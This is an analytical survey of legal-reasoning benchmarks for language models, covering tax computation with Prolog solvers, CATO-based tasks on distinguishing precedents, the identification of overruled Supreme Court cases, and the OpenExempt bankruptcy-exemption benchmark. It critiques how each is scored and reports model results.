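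This route has a further advantage because the gold answers come from the same Prolog rules that the solver runs. Suppose an altered statute sets a threshold at $25,000 but the matching Prolog rule mistakenly has $26,000. A model that applied the statute correctly would be marked wrong, because the gold answer would contain the same mistake as the solver's. The researchers checked the new rules by hand to prevent such mismatches, but any that remained would favour the solver.

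Some models' scores on the solver route also changed substantially when only the statute was different. On tax computation, o1 fell from 79% to 66% and o4-mini from 85% to 69%, while GPT-5 rose from 83% to 89%. The models' task was still to translate the same cases, so these changes do not show that they got better or worse at it. A model may translate a case differently on a second attempt, and a mistake that had no effect under the old rules can matter under the new ones.

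Translating the cases into Prolog also causes errors. On the 172 conceptual cases, all twelve models did worse with the solver than without it, and GPT-5's score fell from 90% to 81%. Many of these cases depend on family relationships, households and dates, and the facts must be written in exactly the form the rules require. For example, the rules treat a house as the "patient" of a residence, not as its location. A model could understand where Alice lives, record the house as a location, and get the wrong answer.

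### When the model must also write the rules

In these experiments, people had already translated the law. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) also tested having the model translate both the statutes and the case. A question counted as unanswered if the resulting program failed to run properly within ten seconds. In another version, the model received the hand-written rules and five similar cases with correct translations. The table gives GPT-5's results on the 100 tax computations, and the last column estimates the average cost to the taxpayer.

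| GPT-5's task | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| Answer directly twice, counting only answers that agree | 73 | 9 | 18 | $219 |
| Translate the statutes and the case | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| Translate the case, with rules and examples supplied | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |

Without the supplied rules, translation gave far fewer right answers than answering directly, but it reduced the number of wrong ones from 24 to 13, mostly by leaving a third of the questions unanswered. GPT-5 got 80% of the other 66 right, little better than its 76% when answering directly. Asking it twice without a logic program, and discarding answers that disagreed, gave 20 more right answers and four fewer wrong ones than translation.

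Translation still comes out cheaper than asking twice, because the cost depends on the size of each error. Jurayj and colleagues calculate it as follows:

- tax overstated: the whole excess
- tax understated by more than $5,000 and more than 10% of the correct amount: 20% of the shortfall
- no answer: $270, the average cost of filing a US tax return
- otherwise: nothing

Charging Alice $8,327 instead of $6,403 would therefore cost $1,924, while an error of the same size in her favour would cost nothing. A few large overstatements can account for most of the average. The estimate for asking twice has a margin of error of $270, larger than the estimate itself, so its ranking against translation is uncertain. The $16 figure is much more precise, with a margin of about $10, but it excludes the work of translating the statutes and examples by hand.

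The best method also depends on the model. OpenAI's o3 got 56 cases right when it answered directly and 75 when it translated both the statutes and the case. Results from the two DeepSeek models in the study, which share a base model, show that translating and solving are separate skills. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason, got 74 right directly but only 40 when translating cases with the rules and examples supplied. DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat version, got 22 right directly and 78 by translating. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning may teach a model to carry out the solver's steps itself, and so to translate less accurately.

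The two papers agree more than Kordjamshidi and colleagues' summary of the earlier one implies. Kordjamshidi and colleagues write that Prolog did not produce more correct decisions than direct answers, and they list GPT-5 with hand-written rules at 50 right and 2 wrong. Those figures come from a stricter procedure, in which two programs had to give the same answer and only one of them used the hand-written rules. With a single program and the hand-written rules, GPT-5 got 86 right, close to Kordjamshidi and colleagues' own result of 83%. Both papers therefore support using a solver when someone has already written the law as a program, but they give much less support to the idea that a model can reliably write that program.

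A solver's answers are also easier to audit, which accuracy scores do not measure. Each answer follows from the facts and rules in the program, so an auditor can find and correct the line that wrongly treats Alice as unmarried. A language model's answer may not follow from the explanation it writes.

Real tax returns are much harder than SARA's nine simplified sections. In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), a test that uses complete returns, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got about 81% of the lines right but only 32% of the returns. *Law And Order* (2026) repeated the test with newer models and rules for the 2025 tax year, and GPT-6 got 38% of the returns right without a formal program. GPT-5.5 scored 17.5% with direct translation into a formal program, but these figures do not compare the two methods because the models were different. Some of the errors in *TaxCalcBench* were very small. Models often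 calculated the tax from the bracket percentages instead of looking it up in a table, which was the correct method, and the slightly different amount made the return wrong.

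## Staged tasks on precedents

Tax statutes state their conditions explicitly, so researchers can turn them into a program that computes the right answer. Precedents are harder to program, because a court decides one dispute and leaves later lawyers to argue about which facts mattered. Still, researchers in AI and law have been writing such arguments as explicit rules since the 1980s. An examiner can use those rules to split an argument about a precedent into a staged task and score each step separately, as others have done with bankruptcy statutes.

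### How lawyers distinguish a precedent

A lawyer who wants a court to follow an earlier case stresses what that case shares with the current one. The opponent tries to distinguish the earlier case by pointing out distinctions, which *Distinguishing* (Ashley, 1987) describes as factual differences tied to reasons for treating two cases differently. A difference in the color of the defendants' offices, for example, is usually not a distinction.

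*Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) discusses an invented example from American trade secret law. This law protects valuable information that a business has tried to keep secret, if someone takes it by improper means or uses it in breach of confidence. In the precedent, the defendant got the information by deception, and the owner won. In the new case, the defendant bribed an employee. The defendant's lawyer can point out that nobody was deceived this time. The owner's lawyer can downplay that distinction by replying that bribery is also an improper means.

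Vincent Aleven and Kevin Ashley built a program called CATO in the 1990s to teach law students these moves. As Bench-Capon (2017) explains in *HYPO's legacy*, CATO reduces each case to a set of factors and arranges them in a hierarchy:

- Factors are typical patterns of fact that favor one side. CATO has 26, such as "the defendant paid an employee to switch sides" (for the plaintiff) and "the plaintiff took no security measures" (for the defendant).
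- Concerns, which CATO calls abstract factors, are intermediate questions, such as whether the plaintiff made an effort to keep the information secret.
- Issues are the points that decide the claim, such as whether the defendant used improper means.

Bribery and deception are separate factors, but both support the issue of improper means. One factor can substitute for another only if they share a concern or issue higher in the hierarchy. The closer that concern or issue is to the factors, the more persuasive the reply.

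### One pair of cases in three tasks

Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, turned this scheme into a test for language models. They generated pairs of cases by sampling four of CATO's factors for each case. The models received the cases as lists of factors rather than stories. For the harder tasks, they also received a diagram of the hierarchy with each link marked strong or weak. A conventional program computed the correct answers.

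The worked example uses a smaller pair of cases. Company A is suing a former employee for taking a trade secret. The company had no security measures and had waived confidentiality, but the employee knew that the information was confidential. In the precedent, Company B lost a similar suit because it had no security measures.

The first task is to list the distinctions. A factor is a distinction if it meets either of these conditions:

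- it favors the side that won the precedent, and is present there but missing from the current case
- it favors the side that lost the precedent, and is present in the current case but missing from the precedent

Company A's case, the current one, has two factors that the precedent, Company B's case, lacks. The waiver favors the employee, whose side won the precedent, so it makes the current case even stronger for the employee and is not a distinction. The employee's knowledge is a distinction because it favors Company A, whose side lost the precedent.

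The next task is to judge a single distinction, using four definitions:

- Effective support: a factor effectively supports a concern or issue if every link leading to it is strong. If any link is weak, the support still counts unless an opposing factor in the same case blocks it, by reaching the same concern or issue through strong links alone.
- Emphasizing: a lawyer can emphasize a distinction if it effectively supports some concern or issue for which the other case has no effective support.
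- Downplaying: a lawyer can downplay a distinction if it effectively supports some concern or issue for which the other case has effective support from a different factor.
- Significance: a distinction is significant if a lawyer can emphasize it and the opponent cannot downplay it.

The employee's knowledge supports the concern that the employee had notice of confidentiality, which in turn supports Company A on the issue of whether the two sides had a confidential relationship. Nothing in Company B's case favors that company on either point. Company A can therefore emphasize the distinction and the employee cannot downplay it, so it is significant. The last task is to find all the significant distinctions in a pair of cases, and this pair has only one.

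Small changes can reverse this result. Suppose Company B's employee had signed a nondisclosure agreement, which strongly supported a confidential relationship. The precedent would then have its own support for that issue, so the employee could downplay the distinction, and it would no longer be significant. Now suppose the agreement supported a confidential relationship only weakly, and Company B had also waived confidentiality, which counted strongly against one. The waiver would block the agreement's support, and the distinction would be significant again.

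Under these definitions, a distinction is significant only if the other case has no support of its own for any concern or issue that the distinction effectively supports. Overlooking one link in the diagram can therefore produce the wrong answer. The test treats even a distant shared issue as a complete reply to a distinction, although CATO treated it as a weak one. A judge might reasonably consider a distinction important even if the test counts it as insignificant.

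### Do the errors simply add up?

Zhang and colleagues gave each model 253 problems per task. The first three columns of figures show the results in per cent. The last two show the score expected on the full set, based on the model's score on single distinctions, if each pair of cases had four or eight distinctions.

| Model | List distinctions | Judge one | Find all significant | Predicted, four | Predicted, eight |
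|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 92.1 | 23.3 | 72 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 85.8 | 21.7 | 54 | 29 |
| Qwen3 235B, thinking | 100 | 78.7 | 34.0 | 38 | 15 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100 | 77.1 | 22.5 | 35 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 64.8 | 11.5 | 18 | 3 |
| Qwen3 235B, non-thinking | 100 | 30.0 | 0.0 | 1 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the listing task as surface-level and conclude that the models cannot yet integrate several steps of legal reasoning reliably. However, an answer to the last task counts as correct only if it names exactly the right set, so one misjudged distinction spoils the whole answer. If a model judges each distinction correctly with probability *p*, a pair has *k* distinctions, and the errors are independent, then

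- expected score on the full set = *p*ᵏ

The researchers do not report how many distinctions the pairs had. The one pair they discuss in detail had four, and two cases with four factors each can have at most eight.

If an answer must get four distinctions right, Qwen3's 78.7% accuracy would give a score of about 38%, close to its actual 34%. Five or six distinctions would account for the scores of GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Strict marking may therefore explain most of the apparent collapse in these three models' scores.

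GPT-5, by contrast, scored 23%, well below the 72% that its 92.1% accuracy predicts with four distinctions per pair, or the 52% with eight. The gap remains if errors aren't independent. Errors that cluster in the same pairs would spoil fewer answers and so raise the prediction. Even if no two errors fell in the same pair, and every pair had eight distinctions, GPT-5 would still get 1 − 8 × 0.079, or about 37%, of the sets right. It must therefore have judged distinctions less accurately when it had to find and judge them all. With four per pair, a score of 23% corresponds to about 69% accuracy on each.

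GPT-5 may have lost accuracy on the full sets because the problems were harder. Zhang and colleagues designed separate scenarios for each task, so the distinctions in the full sets may have involved more blocking or longer paths. GPT-5 may also have worked less carefully when it had more to do. It wrote only 2.2 times as much for a full set as for a single distinction, but Qwen3 wrote only 1.6 times as much and lost far less accuracy.

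Another possible explanation is that the instructions and the answer key don't match. Under the prompt, models must look for alternative support in "the other case", which for Company A's distinction means the precedent. The paper explains the same example by looking in Company A's own case instead. Both methods give the same answer in this example, but would not always do so. The paper's comments on one reasoning trace follow the prompt's method, which makes a mismatch less likely. Counts of the distinctions each model misjudged in the full sets, broken down by kind, would help decide between these explanations.

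None of the tasks involves surface matching. Even the listing task requires a rule, since a model that copied out every factor the cases did not share would wrongly include Company A's waiver. The harder tasks contain little familiar wording to match, because the researchers reduced the facts to labelled factors. A model might still treat a factor called "deception" as important regardless of its place in the diagram, and it may have seen CATO's hierarchy in training, since the hierarchy has been in the academic literature for decades. Replacing the factor names with arbitrary ones would show whether either affects the results.

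Zhang and colleagues suggest that ordinary legal prose may hide the same weakness, because models can retrieve and adapt existing solutions. That is plausible, but they did not test the same problems in prose or report human scores. Law students would be an obvious comparison, since Ashley and Aleven (1997) report in *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases* that CATO taught basic argument skills effectively. Without such a comparison, we can't tell whether 23% is poor for a task in which a single mistake scores zero.

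### Thinking, longer traces and a missed link

The clearest difference between the two versions of Qwen3 is that only one writes out a reasoning trace before answering. This thinking version judged 78.7% of single distinctions correctly, compared with 30.0% for the other version. On full sets, the scores were 34.0% and zero. Writing out intermediate steps evidently helps a great deal with this kind of problem, although the two versions were also trained differently.

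The 30.0% score is odd. The paper defines the single-distinction task as two yes-or-no answers, whether a lawyer can emphasize the distinction and whether the opponent can downplay it. But the prompt calls only for a true-or-false verdict on whether the distinction is significant. If only that verdict was scored, coin flips would have scored about 50%, and reversing every answer from the non-thinking model would have scored 70%, more than Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model may have mostly given one answer regardless of the problem. The researchers don't report how often each verdict was correct, so it is hard to tell how much better the weaker reasoning models did than a model that always gave the same answer.

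They report that models "consistently" used more tokens on wrong answers than on right ones. On single distinctions, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens when wrong and 3,081 when right. But Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly fewer tokens when wrong on both tasks. On full sets, it averaged 6,896 when wrong and 7,371 when right, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's two averages differed by less than 1%.

Where wrong answers took longer, the cause may have been harder problems rather than the extra thinking. A pair with more distinctions and longer paths takes more words to work through and offers more chances to go wrong. A fairer test would be to give a model the same problem many times and compare its long attempts with its short ones. Comparing different models doesn't show whether longer thinking causes errors either, because Qwen3 wrote the most on full sets and did best, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote nearly as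 much and did worst of the reasoning models.

Zhang and colleagues also compare two models' traces on one full-set problem. Both models correctly found the four distinctions. Qwen3 kept restating the definitions and its goal but worked through the hierarchy methodically. It correctly dismissed the plaintiff's disclosure of the information in a public forum because the current case also included a disclosure in negotiations, which helped the defendant on the same concern.

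GPT-OSS 120B's answer was shorter and contained a mistake. One distinction was that the two sides' products were identical, which supported finding that the defendant had used the information and had used improper means. The answer listed no support for either finding in the precedent and labeled the distinction significant. It omitted that the precedent's defendant had used invasive techniques, which strongly supported a finding of improper means.

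The researchers infer that accuracy may require more deliberate reasoning, but two traces on one problem cannot establish that. If GPT-OSS 120B's trace shows how it reached its answer, the model had the correct rule but did not search the diagram fully. A program that listed every path for the model to judge might well prevent this error, which differs from choosing an answer because it looks familiar.

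### Finding the case that the court overruled

A court can also overrule a precedent, declaring that later courts should no longer follow it. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether models could identify overruled precedents in full judicial opinions rather than factor lists.

The study used 236 pairs of U.S. Supreme Court cases in which the majority in the later case had explicitly overruled the earlier one. The models received the text of the overruling case, with a median length of 17,607 words, and answered three questions: which case or cases it overruled, whether it overruled a particular case (it always had), and whether the earlier case had overruled the later one (it never had). For the last two questions they could also answer "unknown". The table gives accuracy in per cent.

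| Model | Name the overruled case | Confirm the true claim | Reject the reversed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2 | 75.4 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3 | 42.4 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5 | 6.4 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8 | 11.9 | 91.9 |
| Qwen3 235B, thinking | 2.1 | 1.3 | 97.5 |

Models easily reject the reversed claim but struggle to confirm the true one, and the researchers conclude from this that models rely on "shallow logical heuristics." Comparing dates is enough to reject the reversed claim, and it is also legally sound, since a court cannot overrule a decision that does not yet exist. A lawyer would answer the same way without reading the opinion. The perfect scores show only that this question does not test comprehension of the opinion.

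Low scores on the true claim also have more than one cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times and "false" only 5 times. It correctly named the overruled case in 173 pairs but confirmed the claim in only 100, so in at least 73 pairs it named the case but did not confirm the overruling when asked directly. That looks more like excessive caution than a failure to understand. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only 3 times but wrongly denied 55 of the overrulings.

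The wrong answers are more informative. *Payne v. Tennessee* overruled two cases, and a response that named only one was marked wrong because the marking again required a complete set. For *Garland v. Washington*, decided in 1914, one response named *Rogers v. Peck*, which the opinion mentions but does not overrule. This error is the closest to surface matching, since the answer is a case name from the right opinion but has the wrong legal relation to the decision. Another response named *Miles v. Graham*, which does not appear in the opinion and was decided in 1925, eleven years after *Garland*. The researchers do not say how common each kind of error was.

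They also found that models did worse on older cases. GPT-5 named the overruled cases correctly in 82.5% of pairs from 1954 onwards, 53.9% from 1882 to 1953, and 35.3% before 1882. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the figures were 74.7%, 72.3% and 64.7%. The earliest period has only 17 pairs, so Gemini's decline amounts to about two cases. The researchers suggest that old-fashioned legal language may explain GPT-5's much larger decline. Memory may also explain it, because lawyers write far more about modern overrulings, and a model could name some of those cases without reading the opinion. Asking the same questions with the text removed would show how many cases a model can name from memory.

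In a subtler version of this task, *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) asked models to classify whether a later court had overruled, criticized, distinguished or merely cited a precedent. On 239 real citations, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with five broad labels, at 79.1%, and GPT-5-mini did best with finer ones, at 67.7%. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 65% and 55%, respectively. Gemini also made the most serious kind of error for a lawyer, missing 9 of the 30 citations that showed a precedent was no longer valid.

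One of the model's errors shows how a surface cue can mislead in real prose. A court had corrected a claimant's overbroad reading of *Kail v. Heckler*, and the model answered that the court had limited the precedent. The passage contained narrowing language next to the case name, but the court was narrowing the claimant's argument and left the precedent unchanged.

All the models in these experiments date from 2025. No one appears to have published results from the staged test or the overruling test on 2026 models, so neither set of scores reliably shows what current models can do.

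### Shared facts and shared legal roles

The objection that matching is itself a way of reasoning is strongest for precedent, because arguing that a new case is like an old one depends on judging how similar they are. Legal theorists disagree about what such judgments involve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* notes that some deny that analogy in law is a form of reasoning. *AARM Wrestling*, which compares analogical and rule-based models of precedent, concludes that the best approach depends partly on one's goals in theorizing about the law.

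Similarity matters, as the objection says, but lawyers count only relevant similarities. Bench-Capon recalls a line of cases in which courts treated a scaffold, an elevator, a coffee urn and a bottle of aerated water as relevantly similar to an automobile. These things have little in common in appearance or use, but each was dangerous without looking dangerous. In property law, lawyers have also compared a disputed baseball with a fox, wild ducks and a whale, because in each case someone was pursuing the thing before anyone owned it.

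Cases can therefore share a legal role without sharing many facts, as bribery and deception do. A model that relies on everyday resemblance will miss the likeness between the coffee urn and the automobile. It may also assign two coffee urns the same role because their facts are similar, even when only one of them is dangerous.

The staged test cannot detect either mistake, because the researchers had already assigned the factors. Even a perfect score on the factor lists would not show whether a model can assign them correctly. Misleading resemblances between facts would do the most damage at that step, when the model must decide whether a payment to an employee counts as bribery or a locked cabinet counts as a security measure.

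Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, studied this step inside three small models. They used a language model to write thousands of short passages, most of them expressing one of CATO's factors, and trained a simple classifier to detect each factor from the numbers a model computes as it processes the text. The classifier separated the passages almost perfectly for all 26 factors. However, a classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the text also separated them almost perfectly, so the result does not show whether the models represent a passage's legal role or just its vocabulary.

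In the smallest model, the same internal feature was the best detector both of information that a competitor could reverse-engineer and of information that the defendant had actually reverse-engineered. These two factors share most of their vocabulary, and both bear on whether the information deserves protection, but only actual reverse-engineering bears on how the defendant obtained it. Zhang and Ashley propose testing with passages that change the legal facts but keep most of the wording, for example by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures. If a supplier locks up the files for its own reasons, the passage still mentions locks and restricted access, but it no longer shows that the plaintiff tried to keep the secret.

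## Staged tasks on statutes

Statutes suit staged tasks too, because lawyers often have to apply several provisions in a fixed order, as in American bankruptcy law, and a mistake in the first can make the rest wrong. People who file for bankruptcy may keep some of their property from creditors by claiming exemptions, each covering one kind of property, usually up to a dollar limit. Each state has its own list of exemptions, and there is also a federal list. Some states let debtors choose between the two lists and others require the state list, but nobody may combine them.

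*OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) turns this process into a benchmark of 9,765 problems. It splits the work into five tasks, each building on the ones before it.

### Five tasks and two assets

In one of the problems, Luis Gonzalez has lived in Pennsylvania since 2020, moves to Arizona in February 2024 and files for bankruptcy that July. His current address is a surface cue that suggests Arizona's exemption list, but a debtor uses a state's list only after living there for the whole 730 days before filing. A debtor who moved between states during that time uses the list of the state where they lived for most of the 180 days before the 730 days began. For Gonzalez that is Pennsylvania, which also lets debtors choose the federal list.

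Suppose he owns no home but has a car worth $6,000 and a coin collection worth $12,000. The federal list in 2024 protected up to $4,450 of a vehicle's value. It also had a "wildcard" exemption, which let someone without a home protect up to $15,425 of any property.

For the car alone, the wildcard is the better choice because it covers the full $6,000. But that leaves only $9,425 for the coins, which no other exemption covers, so creditors can take $2,575. Gonzalez does better if he claims $4,450 of the car under the vehicle exemption and the other $1,550 under the wildcard. That leaves $13,875 of the wildcard, which is enough to cover the coins, so he keeps everything.

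| Task | What the model must find | Answer (tasks 2 to 5 use the federal list only) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Allowable exemptions | Which lists the debtor may use | Pennsylvania's or the federal one |
| 2. Exemption classification | Which exemptions fit each asset | Car: vehicle, wildcard. Coins: wildcard |
| 3. Exemption valuation | The most each exemption could protect, taking each asset separately | Car: $4,450 or $6,000. Coins: $12,000 |
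| 4. Non-exempt assets | The smallest total left unprotected | $0 |
| 5. Optimal exemptions | The full schedule of claims | Car: $4,450 vehicle, $1,550 wildcard. Coins: $12,000 wildcard |

A program generates the problems by drawing facts at random within limits that researchers set on features such as the number of assets and past homes. The assets come from a set of more than 500 that people labelled by hand with every exemption that fits. The program then puts the facts into sentence templates that language models drafted and a legal professional checked. Servantez and colleagues left out provisions that call for judgment, such as those protecting what is "reasonably necessary".

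A second program, the solver, computes the gold answers from a hand-coded version of the statutes. It searches through the lawful ways of assigning exemptions to assets and drops a partial assignment when the remaining exemptions could not make it better than the best found so far. In the final task, any lawful schedule that protects as much as the solver's counts as correct.

The prompts include the statutes, so the models do not have to recall them. The problems are also newer than the models tested, which rules out memorised answers.

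### Scores at three levels

Servantez and colleagues tested 13 models, all from 2024 or 2025, and reported F1 scores. An F1 score combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of all the correct answers that the model gives. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Task 1, advanced | Task 5, basic | Task 5, intermediate | Task 5, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
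| o3 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

No model scored above 0.63 on any advanced task. The final-task scores are also more flattering than they look. They closely fit the formula

- F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

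where *p* is the share of problems solved. If that is how the scoring worked, GPT-5's 0.93, 0.74 and 0.40 mean that it solved about 87%, 59% and 25% of the problems.

The levels differ in several ways at once. A basic problem has two assets, two or three past homes and an unmarried debtor, while an advanced one has six to eight assets, five past homes, a married couple and some irrelevant statements. Separate sets of problems that change one feature at a time show that the number of assets has little effect on the best models' performance. GPT-5 solved about 90% of final tasks with two assets and about 84% with eight.

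The number of past homes matters much more. On the first task, GPT-5 scored 1.00 when the debtor had lived in one home and 0.67 when there were five. Nine of the 13 models scored between 0.65 and 0.71 with five homes, including GPT-4.1, which is far weaker than GPT-5 on most of the later tasks. The similar scores suggest that the models misread the 730-day rule in the same way, or that the solver interprets it differently from the models on the same problems. A breakdown of the wrong answers would help decide between these explanations, but Servantez and colleagues do not give one.

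### The nephew's savings account

One set of problems adds irrelevant facts. In one problem, a savings account is in the debtor's name and its tax form goes to the debtor's address, but the money was an irrevocable gift to a 14-year-old nephew. Debtors can exempt only what they own, so the name on the account is a misleading surface cue. Other added facts describe trips that do not change where the debtor lives. The table shows F1 without and with such facts.

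| Task | GPT-5 | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Allowable exemptions | 0.785 → 0.843 | 0.808 → 0.845 | 0.835 → 0.895 |
| 2. Exemption classification | 0.824 → 0.837 | 0.816 → 0.832 | 0.840 → 0.839 |
| 3. Exemption valuation | 0.771 → 0.755 | 0.737 → 0.734 | 0.767 → 0.784 |
| 4. Non-exempt assets | 0.862 → 0.850 | 0.868 → 0.764 | 0.865 → 0.837 |
| 5. Optimal exemptions | 0.844 → 0.529 | 0.876 → 0.148 | 0.870 → 0.639 |

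The irrelevant facts did little harm before the last task, apart from o3's drop on the fourth. On the last task, by the same formula, GPT-5 fell from solving 73% of problems to 36%, and o3 from 78% to 8%. Servantez and colleagues conclude that models can ignore irrelevant facts in simple tasks but make mistakes when the same facts appear in complex ones.

The scoring may explain much of this contrast. Suppose a model wrongly treats the nephew's account as the debtor's in every task. In the second and third tasks, the score is an average over assets, and if that average covers only the debtor's real assets, including an extra one doesn't lower the score. In the fourth, the unprotected total stays the same as long as there is enough unused exemption to cover the account. In the fifth, the model must write out the whole schedule, and a claim for someone else's money could make the schedule invalid.

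The results for o3 fit this explanation. It still scored 0.764 for the smallest unprotected total, which is hard to find without a good allocation, yet it produced a correct schedule only about 8% of the time. Adding opinions about the assets or the exemptions, which introduce no new property, reduced accuracy much less, and o3 still produced a correct schedule about 62% of the time. If the explanation is right, the models may have followed the surface cue in every task, even though only the last task revealed it. Counting the failed schedules that claim property the debtor does not own would test this.

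### Errors in a step and errors carried forward

A wrong answer to a later task may come from that task or from a mistake in an earlier one. To separate the two, Servantez and colleagues gave models the correct results of earlier steps and measured the change in score:

- carried-forward error = score with correct earlier steps − score without them
- step error = 1 − score with correct earlier steps

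On these problems, each with six assets and four past homes, GPT-5 scored 0.714 when matching assets to exemptions. It scored 0.983 when told which lists the debtor could use, so its carried-forward error was 0.269 and its step error only 0.017. GPT-5 could match a car to the vehicle exemption almost perfectly, but lost most of its marks by using the wrong state's statutes. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 0.575 to 0.803 with the same information, so its two kinds of error were about equal.

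The method gave a stranger result on the fourth task, which was to find the smallest unprotected total. The table shows F1 scores for the six models that Servantez and colleagues classify as reasoning models.

| Model | No help | Given the allowed lists | Given the matching exemptions | Given the value limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.650 | 0.917 | 0.588 | 0.557 |
| o3 | 0.681 | 0.907 | 0.529 | 0.539 |
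| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.662 | 0.840 | 0.567 | 0.563 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.582 | 0.709 | 0.499 | 0.458 |
| o4-mini | 0.427 | 0.649 | 0.524 | 0.407 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.414 | 0.735 | 0.519 | 0.531 |

The first four models did worse when given the matching exemptions or the value limits than with no help. For GPT-5, the matching exemptions imply a carried-forward error of −0.062, but an amount of error can't be negative. Servantez and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning rewards models for solving a problem from start to finish, so a half-finished solution disrupts them.

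But the matching exemptions helped all six models on the longer final task, where GPT-5's score rose from 0.611 to 0.780. If models generally had difficulty with half-finished solutions, it should have shown up on that task too. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, also did worse on the fourth task with the matching exemptions, falling from 0.481 to 0.361.

The prompts that include solved steps may instead have left out other information. The one published prompt of this kind omits where the debtors used to live and which exemption lists they may use. It shows, for example, that a pair of boots qualifies under two federal exemptions and two from Oregon, but the model has to work out that the federal and Oregon exemptions belong to separate lists that cannot be combined. That prompt is for the final task, whose instructions tell the model to select one jurisdiction. If the prompts for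 the fourth task omitted the same information and lacked that instruction, a model could easily have merged the lists or reported totals for the wrong ones.

Comparing scores with and without a solved step shows where the model goes wrong only if the two prompts are otherwise identical. A cleaner test would keep the debtor's past homes and the allowed lists in every prompt and add the solved steps one at a time. The result for matching assets to exemptions is more reliable because the supplied lists were exactly what the model needed from the first step.

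Low scores could also result from the limit on output length, which Servantez and colleagues set at 16,384 tokens per answer, including any reasoning. Models can run out of tokens before they answer, as Li and colleagues found in their test of Chinese statute versions. However, the marking program would usually be unable to read an answer cut off this way, and only 2 of GPT-5's roughly 7,800 answers in the required format were unreadable. The worst reasoning models had 34 each. This explanation also conflicts with the results on the fourth task, where part of the work was already done and models should have needed fewer tokens.

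### Recovering a statute's exceptions

The OpenExempt solver relies on people who had already worked out how the exemptions fit together. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Statute to Control Flow*, tested whether models can work out the structure of a rule themselves. Take an invented rule: "A shop must refund returned goods, except goods made to order, unless they are faulty." The exception has an exception of its own, which gives three branches:

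- not made to order: refund
- made to order and not faulty: no refund
- made to order and faulty: refund

A model that attached "unless they are faulty" to the main rule would deny a refund for a faulty off-the-shelf kettle. A model that ignored the phrase would deny a refund for a faulty made-to-order suit. Chen, Li and colleagues call the second mistake silent scope omission, because the answer reads well and is right for most customers.

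Their benchmark has 2,290 items from Chinese law, U.S. tax law, the EU's data protection regulation and company policies. For each item, the model must produce a tree in which every condition and exception points to the exact words that create it. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with an F1 of 0.45 for finding the right passages and 0.25 for linking them. The researchers conclude that models can find the relevant text but struggle to identify which clause overrides which.

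Those two figures do not show that linking is the harder part, because a link can match only if the passages at both ends match. If a model gets each passage right 45% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get both right about 20% of the time, which is below Gemini's score of 0.25.

The results for nested exceptions are more informative. GPT-5.2's score for links was 0.22 on provisions with no exception, 0.18 on those with one layer, and 0.07 on those with two or more. The researchers also compared provisions of similar length and attribute the decline to nesting. But the models were no worse at reproducing the overall pattern of exceptions in deeply nested provisions. They often got the structure right but linked it to the wrong words.

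People also find the task hard. The legally trained annotators agreed on the full pattern of exceptions in only 65.9% of cases before discussing their differences, so some of the models' mismatches may reflect defensible readings.

The benchmark includes 500 Chinese provisions with official English versions. Translation should change the wording but not the answer, so a model should produce the same tree from both versions. Agreement between a model's two trees averaged 0.38 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.30 for GPT-5.2, on a scale where 1 means identical structure. Model error doesn't account for all of the disagreement, because a translation can blur which clause an exception modifies.

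Giving a model a tree of the statute did not reliably help it answer legal questions. On LegalBench tasks, the tree raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy from 37.8% to 42.0% but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 45.7% to 41.1%. In cases decided by an exception, DeepSeek gained 6.25 percentage points, while GPT-4o-mini still lost about four.

### Judging conditions separately

*Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) divides the work between a language model and a program much as the SARA tax experiments did, except that the model judges whether each condition of the rule holds and the program only combines those judgments.

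The researchers tested 11 models on LegalBench's 94 hearsay questions and on equal numbers of questions about scientific abstracts and eligibility for clinical trials. Structured decomposition averaged an F1 of 79.8%, against 75.2% for showing the model a few solved examples and 74.1% for chain of thought (telling the model to reason step by step). The gain in accuracy over chain of thought was smaller, from 77.6% to 80.0%. The method made models answer "yes" more often, and when this catches cases they would otherwise miss, it raises F1 more than accuracy.

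On hearsay, the method scored 75.9%, no better than chain of thought at 76.4%. Combining the conditions is easy once a model has judged them, but it is hard to decide what a remark like Arthur's warning about the car is meant to prove.

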